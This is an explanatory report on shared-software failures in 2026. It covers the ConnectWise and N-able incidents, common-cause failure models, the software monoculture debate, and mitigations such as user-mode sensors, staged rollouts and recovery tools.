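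Customers therefore had to search their own tenants for new application credentials, unfamiliar roles, altered mail-forwarding rules and anything else the intruders might have left. ConnectWise could not see into the tenants to do this for them, and it warned that a search that found nothing could still have missed activity the logs had not captured.

Legitimate automation made the search harder. Huntress saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles at roughly 50 organisations, a step investigators would also expect from an attacker. The technical details matched ConnectWise's own software, so this was probably normal behaviour.

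Attackers who took over servers running N-able's N-central management software installed tunnels on the computers those servers managed. The tunnels used a legitimate Cloudflare service that connects outwards and so passes most firewalls. They survived restarts and kept working after N-able's customers had updated their servers, so customers had to find and remove them on each machine.

ConnectWise's shutdown also prevented customers from making new backups or restoring old ones from 17 October until at least 28 October, when ConnectWise began bringing the service back in phases. Each client's backups resumed only after an administrator had approved a new application. Microsoft issues this application short-lived tokens through a configured trust relationship, which replaces a stored secret that an intruder could copy and reuse. This should make the credential harder to steal, but the application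 still needs access to every mailbox it backs up.

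## How shared software makes failures coincide

The organisations that lost their Microsoft 365 backups in October 2026 had little in common except ConnectWise's application, and they all lost them on the same day. Outage planning usually focuses on how often one organisation's systems fail. When many organisations depend on the same software, how many fail at once also matters, because hospitals, airlines and repair teams rely on one another for spare capacity.

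### Single points of failure, monocultures and concentrated markets

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. A monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software and therefore share its flaws. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) defines a monoculture as an environment in which most systems run apparently identical software for some or all services. Market concentration is high when a few vendors earn most of the revenue.

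A hospital that keeps all its disk-recovery keys on one server has a single point of failure, even if no other hospital uses that server's software. A thousand identical PCs form a monoculture, but none is a single point of failure, because any one can break without stopping the rest. They fail together only if something reaches them all, such as a worm or a faulty update.

A monoculture can also exist among competing vendors. In autumn 2026 attackers used the same PHP flaws against firewalls from Check Point and Palo Alto Networks, so a company that had bought one of each for safety could have had both compromised. But one vendor may dominate a market with several products that share little code, in which case the risk that they will all fail at once is lower than sales figures suggest.

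### One outage a year, or a hundred at once

Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious computer outage in a given year. The expected number of outages is 100 × 0.01, or one a year. This is true whether the hospitals' outages have unrelated causes or a single shared cause that stops all of them, but the two cases differ in almost every other way:

| In a given year | Independent causes | One fully shared cause |
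|---|---|---|
| Expected outages | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no outage | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more outages | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 hospitals have an outage | Effectively zero (10⁻²⁰⁰) | 1% |

The hospitals that share a cause of failure look safer in most years. They have a 90% chance of going a decade without an outage, so a good record is weak evidence that their arrangement is safe.

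The difference matters most when a hospital has to divert patients. If one hospital loses its systems, ambulances can take emergency cases to its neighbours, which may have to delay routine work. If the neighbours have lost theirs too, the ambulances have nowhere better to go. Each outage therefore does more harm when more of the other hospitals are down, and the average of one a year doesn't reflect this. Two day-long outages in the same year overlap only about once in 180 cases if their causes are unrelated, but every time if they share a cause. Planners have reason to take the shared case seriously, because interruptions affected 759 US hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage.

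### Why a backup helps less than expected

Most real systems fall between full independence and full dependence. A hospital may keep patient records on two servers in different buildings, with separate power supplies, but run the same sensor on both. A bad update to the sensor could stop both servers, even though a fire would probably destroy only one.

Reliability engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model, which they first used for safety equipment in nuclear plants. Let p be the chance that one system fails, and b the share of its failures that come from a common cause. The chance that both systems fail is then approximately:

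P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, which takes out both systems. The second is the chance that both fail separately. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If failures were fully independent, it would be 0.0001. Losing both systems is therefore about eleven times as likely even when only a tenth of failures have a common cause.

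Adding a third server with the same sensor barely helps. In the simplest version of the model, the common cause stops all three, so the chance of losing everything falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving b would reduce that chance to 0.00059 with just two servers. The hospital would do better to run a different sensor on the second server than to buy a third, provided the two sensors fail for different reasons.

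The model's weakness is that it needs an estimate of b. Engineers can estimate b for pumps from long failure records, but severe common-cause failures of security software are rare and vendors change the software constantly, so any precise value for two endpoint sensors would be largely a guess.

### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

Aircraft and railway engineers have used N-version programming, which relies on the idea that independently written programs have a b of almost zero. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. If the versions' faults are unrelated, two versions will very rarely fail on the same input.

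*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote programs from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

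Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while the statistics Knight and Leveson report imply about 126 if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and a particular California program failed on all of them, though less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

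The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lay on a straight line, which students could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. Some remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The researchers blamed a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

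Diversity still helped a great deal. According to the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, while two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13, an improvement of roughly 50 times. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 0.4 joint failures, an improvement of more than 1,900 times. In the beta-factor model, the result corresponds to an average b of about 0.02, although the programs differed widely.

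Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Their original paper acknowledges that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, that most of the students had little work experience, and that the result might not extend to other applications. It supports the modest claim that engineers should not assume that program versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify this assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require.

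Like the students, rival security vendors write their own code, but they all have to parse the same awkward file formats and use the same Windows interfaces. The researcher p0w1_ found a flaw that let an ordinary user disable most vendors' sensors, which suggests that developing products separately doesn't make their weaknesses unrelated.

N-version programming used to be limited mainly to safety-critical systems because of its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with them again. However, these versions aren't necessarily independent, because programs written by the same AI model may share its errors.

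### The case against monocultures

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea of common-cause failure to society as a whole. At the time, Windows accounted for 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the report, but said the seven security specialists who wrote it had reached their conclusions independently.

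They argued that a computer attack can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or it can spread uncontrollably from machine to machine. Governments know where the unique targets are and can concentrate defences around them. Spreading attacks are harder to stop because they start among ordinary users, who have powerful computers but little security training. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

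Redundancy does not solve this problem, since the same attack works on a spare machine with the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted diversity, and proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, called the extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty". A popular product attracts more attackers, and malware written for it spreads faster because each machine it tries to infect is more likely to run that product. Shared software is also a risk when nobody is attacking, because a faulty update reaches every customer through the vendor's own delivery channel.

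Under the 50% limit, the 100 hospitals in the example could be split evenly between two products, each with an independent 1% chance a year of stopping all its users. The expected number of hospital outages is still one a year. The chance of a mass outage doubles to about 2%, but nearly all mass outages would stop only half the hospitals, and the chance of losing all 100 falls from 1% to 0.01%. Patients benefit most if neighbouring hospitals choose different products. If every hospital in the north uses one product and every hospital in the south uses the other, a national limit does little for ambulance crews in either region, because all the hospitals near them would still fail together.

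The 2003 report suggested assuming by default that Microsoft's products had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. That range deserves less trust than the rest of the report, because it came from applying a rule of thumb to the volume of code, not from counting flaws. The argument about shared flaws doesn't depend on the range, since a well-written product can also fail everywhere at once.

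### The replies

Four years later, the US Air Force wanted all its new desktop computers to run nearly the same software. It commissioned two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, to hold a workshop on the dangers. They were more favourable to monoculture than Geer, because they concluded that the danger depended on the kind of attack.

Some attacks exploit configuration mistakes. A monoculture helps against these, because experts can design one secure configuration and install it everywhere. Other attacks exploit bugs in the software, and a monoculture makes these attacks worse. Birman and Schneider recommended artificial diversity as a remedy. Windows Vista, for example, arranged parts of the operating system's memory differently on each machine, so an exploit that relied on a particular address might work on one machine and only crash another. A third kind of attack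 exploits the trust between machines on the same network. Diversity can help the attacker here, because a network with many kinds of machine has more flaws to choose from, and one compromised machine can provide a way into the rest.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that the usual view of monocultures oversimplifies and misleads, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer drew a different lesson from Vista, taking Microsoft's new direction as "total vindication". He had lost his job as a security company's chief technology officer after the 2003 report.

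The case for the Air Force's plan assumed that configuration mistakes were the main source of attacks, but Schneider acknowledges that the workshop had no data on this. Automated diversity also gives little protection against many of the failures that privileged software has caused since. Rearranging memory makes it harder to exploit a parsing flaw like those in Defender, but it would not have prevented the crash caused by the missing 21st input to CrowdStrike's driver, and it can't stop a valid Intune command from wiping a laptop. Even when it works as intended, it often turns a break-in into a crash. A crash is the better outcome for a database of secrets, but a hospital may need the machine to stay on.

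In *Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, later listed three flaws in its argument. He first pointed out that computers differ much more than genetically identical potatoes do. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the others had different firewalls, patches, settings or antivirus programs. This is a good point about worms but a weaker one about updates, because none of those differences stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file.

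He also thought that the report had underestimated the cost of diversity, and that two products are little better than one because an attacker can look for the weaker. Loic Nageleisen, a reader commenting on Schneier's essay, replied that the comparison should be between countries, since half of a country's companies could keep running if they used a different system. He added that his own workplace had got through a faulty McAfee update thanks to a few Linux and Mac computers. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates the main benefit of diversity, which is that some machines keep working.

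### What diversity costs

If each of three products has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one product has one is:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%

An organisation that used only one of the three products would face a 10% chance of a flaw, but the chance that all three have a flaw is 0.1%.

Which figure matters depends on what the organisation has to protect. If an attacker who breaks into any machine can go on to steal the patient database, a failure in any of the three products puts the database at risk, so using three has nearly tripled the hospital's risk. If the hospital can treat patients as long as one group of computers works, three products are far better, because all three would have to fail to stop treatment. The hospital may want both to protect its data and to keep treating patients, and it can get closer to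 this by separating the three groups of machines so that an intruder in one can't easily enter the others. Installing all three products on every PC would be the worst choice for availability, since a crash in any of their kernel drivers would stop the machine.

If three separate hospitals each pick a different product, each hospital's chance of a flaw is still 10%, not 27%, just as it would be if they all used the same one. But their flaws need not appear together. Diversity between organisations therefore avoids much of the drawback of diversity within one.

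Running several products still takes work. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003), an early reply to Geer, objected that a company with two operating systems has to watch for vulnerabilities in both. Schneier doubted that two systems would need twice the money and expertise, because some skills carry over, but he expected one system run by experts to be safer than two run by people who know each less well. That gives a small hospital with two IT staff good reason to run only one.

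The supply of suitable products also limits diversification. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation divided its machines among ten unrelated operating systems, any one flaw would put only about 10% of them at risk. He then dismissed the idea because nobody could find more than about three suitable systems. Buyers of endpoint security have more choice, though most of the products run on Windows.

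### How a product on so few machines could stop so much

The July 2024 outage hit an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, but most belonged to organisations and some were servers that other computers relied on.

Dependence between organisations then spread the effects further. A flight may need working systems at the airline, two airports, a baggage handler, a fuel supplier and several others. Suppose it needs ten organisations, each with an independent one-in-five chance of using the affected product. The chance that none of them uses it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 89% of flights depend on the product even though only one in five organisations uses it. Even with a 1% share, nearly 10% of flights would depend on it. These figures measure exposure rather than cancellations, because some organisations can fall back on paper for a few hours.

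The Coop supermarkets that closed in 2021 depended on Kaseya through a supplier, so Coop would not have appeared on any list of Kaseya's customers.

A repeat could probably affect more than 8.5 million devices. In October 2026 CrowdStrike claimed that its platform was deployed across hundreds of millions of devices. This marketing figure does not separate Windows from other systems, but it suggests that a fault reaching all of the company's sensors could do much more damage.

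### How concentrated the market is

The market-research company IDC measures endpoint security vendors by revenue. CrowdStrike's *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report, July 2021-June 2022* shows CrowdStrike leading the market for "modern" endpoint security in the year to June 2022, with 17.7% to Microsoft's 16.4%. Microsoft has since overtaken it and, citing IDC, puts its own share at 25.8% in 2023 and 28.6% in 2024.

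The largest vendors' combined share of sales has also grown. IDC (2023) found that the top six vendors' share of the corporate market rose from 48.7% in 2021 to 55.2% in 2022, while the market grew from $10.1 billion to $13.1 billion. By June 2026 the market was worth $18 billion, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *Gartner names 6 ‘leaders’ in $18bn endpoint protection market* (2026).

MarketsandMarkets' *Endpoint Security Market* gives a much lower estimate: ten top companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, together hold only 31–40% of the market. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's 28.6% for Microsoft alone, so the two firms probably define the market differently. IDC's figures are the better guide to business customers because IDC counts corporate products separately.

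None of these figures amounts to a monopoly. IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented, with no dominant vendor and shares that vary by customer size. But revenue is a poor measure of how many machines would fail together. Defender Antivirus comes with Windows, so it can protect a PC whose owner has never paid Microsoft for security software. A worldwide average also doesn't show whether all the hospitals in one city have bought the same sensor.

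The limit that Geer and colleagues proposed has the same weakness. They wrote it for operating systems, but even if governments had applied it to endpoint sensors worldwide, CrowdStrike's share in 2024 would have been far below the 50% limit, and the outage could have happened exactly as it did.

### Why organisations choose the same vendors

Procurement is the best documented pressure towards uniformity. Schneider lists the Air Force's practical reasons for its standard desktop: identical machines are cheaper to administer, staff who change posts need less retraining, and more users share the cost of expertise. In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) criticises US federal agencies for similar uniformity in their communications and collaboration software. He considers the risk manageable for most systems but a threat to national security in government ones.

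Buyers of security software are also reducing their number of vendors, which IDC attributes to a crowded market and a wish for more efficient operations. A company that buys its sensor, email filter and login protection from one supplier can manage them from a single console, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that vendors are under pressure to offer this. Consolidation saves staff time, but it also lets one stolen administrator password or faulty update affect more systems.

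Published rankings narrow the choice further. The research company Gartner named the same six vendors as "Leaders" in endpoint protection in each of the four years up to 2026. Buyers generally treat such rankings as one input among several, but a manager can more easily defend choosing a highly ranked product if something goes wrong. If many managers shortlist only the leaders, they will all be choosing from the same six vendors.

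Regulation and insurance probably also lead organizations to choose the same software, though there is less evidence of how strong this effect is. After the SolarWinds compromise, the US government required civilian agencies to deploy endpoint detection and response software. Agencies could choose their own vendor, but an agency with a deadline will tend to prefer a supplier that already has government approval and experience with large installations. Cyber insurers often ask applicants whether they run such software, and applicants may expect fewer questions about a well-known product than about an obscure one.

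Each of these decisions can be reasonable for the organisation that makes it. A hospital that chooses the same sensor as its neighbours can hire people who already know how to run it. If it chose a less common sensor, it would pay for the extra training, but much of the benefit would go to other hospitals' patients, who could go there during the next shared outage. Buyers who choose separately are therefore likely to end up with less varied software than their region needs.

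To correct this, a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* notes that there is no agreed threshold for an IT monoculture. For hospitals, a useful measure would record which sensor each one runs and which other hospitals take its patients when its systems fail.

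## Ways to limit the damage and what they cost

Hospitals and their suppliers can reduce the damage from a shared failure, even though a hospital can rarely persuade its neighbours to buy a different security sensor. They can reduce the software's privileges, limit how many machines one update or command reaches, slow its spread, or speed up the repair. Most of these measures either take staff time or reduce protection against fast-moving attacks.

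### Moving sensors out of the kernel

Four months after the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make Windows machines harder to crash and easier to repair. In its November 2024 blog post *Windows security*, Microsoft promised functions that would let antivirus products run in user mode. David Weston, its security chief for Windows, told CRN that customers and governments had asked for an alternative to kernel mode (*Microsoft OS security CVP Weston is working with competitors to improve deployment*).

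Microsoft scheduled a private preview of the Windows endpoint security platform for July 2025, open to selected vendors (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It released the platform for general use on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes the aim as "reducing reliance on kernel-mode components", which is more modest than removing them.

With the new platform, Microsoft's kernel code monitors files, processes, the registry and the objects through which programs use Windows resources, and passes events to the vendor's sensor in user mode. The sensor applies its detection rules and, in the cases the platform supports, can request that Windows block the activity, as ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains. A mistake like CrowdStrike's would then probably crash only the sensor's process.

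Vendors will take time to adopt the platform. Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint planned to support it by the end of 2026, and ESET by February 2027. Support in CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender was due in the first quarter of 2027, though Defender's version would only be a preview. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI planned support for the first half of that year. CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel protections. Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026) reports that it has not given a date by which all vendors will have left the kernel. A faulty Falcon driver could therefore still crash Windows in late 2026. Servers need the same protection as Windows 11 PCs, since the 2024 update crashed servers too.

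Windows specialists raised three objections when Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, asked about the project in March. Pavel Yosifovich, who trains developers in Windows internals, said that a kernel driver can stop a new process before it does anything, while user-mode software is notified only afterwards. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that a user-mode sensor has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so each can attack the other. Yosifovich also expected user-mode sensors to be slower, and Tony Anscombe of ESET feared that customers who noticed a slowdown would switch protections off.

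Whether warnings arrive too late depends on how Microsoft designs the interface, since its kernel code could hold an operation until the sensor responds. Tampering is harder to prevent, because a malicious driver can kill even a protected process. Only independent tests can show whether the design is fast enough, but Geller found that the project was secretive and that participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

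Apple made a similar change earlier. In 2019 it gave Mac security products a user-mode interface that can hold an event until the product allows or denies it, and began phasing out third-party kernel extensions. From 2020, macOS blocked by default the kinds of extensions Apple had replaced. Apple's experience shows that user-mode products can block activity before it happens. It is weaker evidence that moving products out of the kernel prevents outages, because Macs escaped the July 2024 crash when CrowdStrike's faulty file was only for Windows.

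Apple also had less of a competition problem because, unlike Microsoft, it doesn't sell a major rival to these products. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that competing security products could use the same Windows interfaces as its own. After the 2024 outage, a Microsoft spokesman said that agreement was why the company couldn't close the kernel as Apple had. But the promise was about equal access, so Microsoft could probably close the kernel and still keep its promise if it moved Defender out too. If Defender kept access to information that rivals could no longer get, a reliability measure would give Microsoft a competitive advantage.

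Rival vendors would also depend more on Microsoft's code. If the new component missed a type of attack or failed after an update, many sensors could fail to detect attacks at the same time, even on machines whose owners had chosen different vendors to avoid this.

A sensor outside the kernel can still do a lot of damage. It can hang while Windows waits for its response, slow every file operation, or quarantine a program that Windows needs. McAfee's 2010 false positive would have been just as harmful from user mode. The file-handling flaws in Defender would also remain, because they affect a service that runs as SYSTEM.

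### When a staged rollout pays

Microsoft now requires the security vendors in its partner programme to release updates to one group of machines at a time, called a deployment ring, and to watch for problems before updating the next. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), vendors must also test their incident response procedures. After the outage, CrowdStrike added stages to the rollout of its content updates and gave customers some control over when and where those updates install.

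If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines affected in July 2024, it would have exposed 85,000. To limit the damage to those machines, it would also have had to wait long enough to see the crashes before sending the file to more. An average of 109,000 machines a minute received the file and crashed, so at that pace a 1% stage would have finished in under a minute. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so a second stage that began after half an hour would have gone out before the withdrawal.

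Waiting leaves the remaining machines without the new protection. Suppose a vendor holds an update back from a group of machines. If the update is bad, each of those machines avoids a crash. If it is good, some of them may catch malware that the update would have stopped. The number of machines appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so staging pays when:

chance of a bad update × harm per crash > infections per machine-hour × hours of delay × harm per infection

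In an invented example, one update in 10,000 is bad, a crash costs $500 and an infection costs $5,000. The left side is $0.05 per machine. With a four-hour delay, staging saves money unless the missing update lets through more than one extra infection an hour for every 400,000 machines. That is about 21 an hour across 8.5 million machines. With a one-hour delay, the threshold rises to 85 an hour.

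A fast-spreading attack can shorten the worthwhile delay. If one machine in 10,000 would catch the malware each hour without the update, waiting costs $0.50 per machine-hour, and the longest worthwhile delay is six minutes. This supports keeping a first stage even in an emergency, but making it very short. CrowdStrike has not described any emergency behind its July 2024 update, so a delay of several hours would probably have cost customers almost nothing.

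The formula treats every crash as equally harmful, so it understates the value of staging when hospitals need one another's spare capacity. It also leaves out infection spreading between machines, so it understates the harm of waiting. Finally, it assumes that the first machines to get an update will reveal the fault, but those machines may all be similar, as volunteers' machines often are. If a faulty update affects a configuration found on one machine in 1,000, a random group of 85,000 should include about 85 of them, but a group of volunteers may include none. Crashed machines can't report that they have crashed, so the vendor also has to notice which ones have stopped reporting.

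If customers control when updates are installed, a hospital can update its office PCs before those in intensive care. But some customers will postpone updates for much too long. Attackers were still using a flaw in Check Point's management servers almost three months after the company fixed it. A safer default is for the vendor to release the update in stages automatically and let customers add a limited delay.

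Organisations already have to make this choice for Windows itself. Microsoft's *February 24, 2026—KB5077241 (OS Builds 26200.7922 and 26100.7922) Preview* (2026) distinguishes a gradual rollout, which delivers features in phases, from a normal one, which goes to all eligible devices at once. An organisation that wants to stage a normal rollout has to do so itself. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* also suggests trying Microsoft's optional preview releases in the fourth week of each month, which requires spare machines and someone to check them.

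Automated checks can fail too. In October 2025 an invalid configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites and applications around the world. Microsoft's safeguards should have blocked the change, but a software bug stopped them from working, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Vendors therefore need to test their safeguards with files they know are bad, in addition to testing each new release.

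### Approvals, limits and expiring access

Staged updates don't protect against an intruder who sends a valid command to every machine. A management console can limit the damage by refusing large commands from a single administrator. The reported attack on Stryker erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. If the console had allowed only 100 wipes an hour without further approval, the attackers could have erased about 300 in that time. An organisation that needed to clear 5,000 old tablets would have to plan ahead, but that is a minor inconvenience for such a rare task.

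Requiring a second administrator to approve mass commands, as CISA recommends, works only if an intruder can't control both accounts. The Stryker attackers reportedly created their own Global Administrator account. If the rule had let any administrator approve, they could have requested the wipe from one account and approved it from another. The approver's account therefore needs separate protection, and nobody should be able to turn the rule off alone. Administrators will also start approving requests without reading them if they see too many, so it makes sense to let one person wipe a single stolen laptop without waiting for approval and to require a second approval only for larger actions.

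There is little public evidence that such rules have stopped an attack. This is only a weak reason to doubt them, because refused commands are rarely reported.

Microsoft sets different limits on a Defender feature that automatically cuts a suspicious PC off from most of the network. The feature, in preview since May 2026, applies only to employees' workstations and keeps the PC connected to Defender. IT-Administrator's *Preview* (2026) reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set time, and that administrators can exempt critical devices or keep chosen programs connected. They can also end the isolation early, using a downloadable script if the PC has stopped responding. The expiry limits the harm from a false positive even if nobody notices it, but it can also reconnect a PC that is still infected.

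CrowdStrike (2026) says its AI agents can pause when they try to use a sensitive tool and wait for an analyst to approve or reject the request. Customers can choose fully autonomous operation instead. The announcement gives no test results.

Short-lived access limits how long an intruder can use stolen privileges. Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026) describes administrator protection, a Windows feature that grants administrator rights only when a task needs them and asks the user to confirm their identity. Microsoft leaves it off by default, so most organisations won't benefit until someone enables it.

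In cloud services, expiring tokens can replace stored secrets that work for years. They might not have stopped the sweep of ConnectWise's customers, which took 2 hours and 21 minutes, because an intruder inside the supplier's systems could have requested new tokens. But that access would have ended once the supplier removed the intruder, whereas a thief can keep using a stored secret after leaving the supplier's network. The disadvantage is that customers come to depend on the service that issues the tokens. If tokens last an hour and that service fails, customers can lose access to working systems within the hour.

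### Rollback, remote repair and recovery keys

The July 2024 repair took so long mainly because staff had to visit machines that could not start. As part of its resiliency work, Microsoft has since built Quick Machine Recovery (Microsoft, 2025). When a PC repeatedly fails to start, the tool opens the Windows recovery environment, connects to the network and looks for a fix. Microsoft has also improved the recovery environment's support for company networks and added an Intune client, so an organisation's own staff can send repairs.

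With this in place, one central fix could have deleted CrowdStrike's faulty file on many of the crashed machines. But no outage of that size has tested it yet, and someone would still have to repair in person any PC that can't reach the network. Remote repair also creates another powerful channel, which anyone who took over the console could use to change machines whose normal defences had not started.

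Automatic rollback is quicker when the machine still works or has kept a good copy. Microsoft's point-in-time restore returns a PC's programs, settings and personal files to a recent automatic copy, though users may lose whatever they have done since. Microsoft began previewing it in November 2025, according to the company's *Ignite 2025 Windows at the frontier of work* (2025), and included it in the 2026 Windows release. Known Issue Rollback can reverse one change in a faulty Windows update and leave the others in place, which avoids reopening every flaw that the update fixed.

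Azure's 2025 outage is evidence that rollback works but can be slow. Microsoft noticed the failure within 20 minutes of its start at 15:45 UTC. It froze configuration changes and restored the last working version, but did not finish until about midnight. Microsoft loaded the old configuration in phases because loading it everywhere at once could have overloaded the machines that were coming back.

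Some faults last longer because engineers can't simply roll back the update that caused them. A Windows security update of September 2026 stopped certain USB audio devices from working. Microsoft fixed some of the symptoms in October and the rest in November, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026). A company whose call centre used affected headsets could skip the update, but it would also miss the security fixes.

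@IT also reports that updates to the certificates Windows checks at startup have unexpectedly sent some PCs into BitLocker recovery. Organisations can prepare by keeping a protected copy of their recovery keys somewhere that doesn't depend on the machines the keys unlock. Printing thousands of keys creates a theft risk, so an encrypted copy on a separate, rarely connected computer is probably better. Staff also need to practise opening it.

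### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 tested many of these measures. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* lists explanations from Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and Apple. Business Today's *After ‘Black October’ comes ‘Blackout November’* covers United Airlines, and HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* adds the National Security Agency.

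| Organisation | Date in November | What failed | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–14 | Outlook, Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 services | A defect introduced in July, which heavy traffic exposed |
| FAA | 13 | The network that serves air traffic control, which halted departures nationwide for almost five hours | A flood of data from two sites, one with a new router |
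| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Online banking and transfers, which slowed down | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises |
| United Airlines | 16 | Applications that pilots use before departure | No detailed cause reported |
| Apple | 17 | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |
| NSA | 17 | A classified internal network | Disruption during scheduled maintenance |

All of these organisations denied suffering a cyberattack or said they had no evidence of one. NDTV Profit concludes that the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and Apple each came from a routine change, but this slightly overstates the evidence for Chase, which confirmed only a bug.

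According to Microsoft's preliminary report on its outage, as described in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), about 14% of the capacity of its gateway servers was already unavailable when teams switched some traffic to another route. This routine procedure sent more traffic through the gateways and exposed the July defect. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the ones that still worked. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each server would have faced about five times its usual load.

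A staged rollout in July would probably not have found this defect, since it did no visible harm for about four months. Sending traffic to spare machines, a standard recovery measure, then spread the failure. Engineers can prevent this by making servers refuse some requests before they become overloaded, which denies service to some users to keep it running for others.

A contractor had been installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when the FAA's older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The agency helped to stabilise the network by blocking that site and a radar facility in Texas, and it switched off a broadcasting function on the new routers. It was still looking for the root cause the next day. Replacing one router before the others is a form of staging, but the first stage can limit damage only if it is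 separated from the rest of the network.

Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The FAA chose to fail closed by keeping aircraft on the ground, which was expensive but reasonable when controllers could not rely on the information reaching them.

The effects of Microsoft's outage depended heavily on whether people had another way to work. Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026) reports that courts in Scotland postponed cases and that British ambulance and health staff could not send patient data normally. The Indian airline IndiGo lost email support but said its flights were unaffected, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Teams was a poor backup for email because both ran on Microsoft 365. A phone list and a separate messaging service would have helped, although staff would have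 had to keep the list current.

A research firm in Michigan estimated the economic loss at almost $7 billion. Realitatea Financiară also suggests that Microsoft might have to refund $800 million in subscriptions for each day of the outage. That figure can't be right, because it implies subscription revenue of about $290 billion a year, more than Microsoft's total revenue in its 2025 financial year.

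### Whether hurried patching was to blame

Several officials and security specialists linked the outages to AI tools that find software flaws. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the US Senate intelligence committee, said that defenders learn of more flaws, rush to fix them before attackers can use them, and sometimes break their systems (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, citing the Financial Times). Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing (*Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech*, The Straits Times, 2026).

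The NSA outage fits this explanation best. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after October's alert about PHP had stopped some systems from coming back up, including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Anne Neuberger, now a partner at an investment firm, said she suspected that multiple patches were responsible, but she was guessing as an informed outsider.

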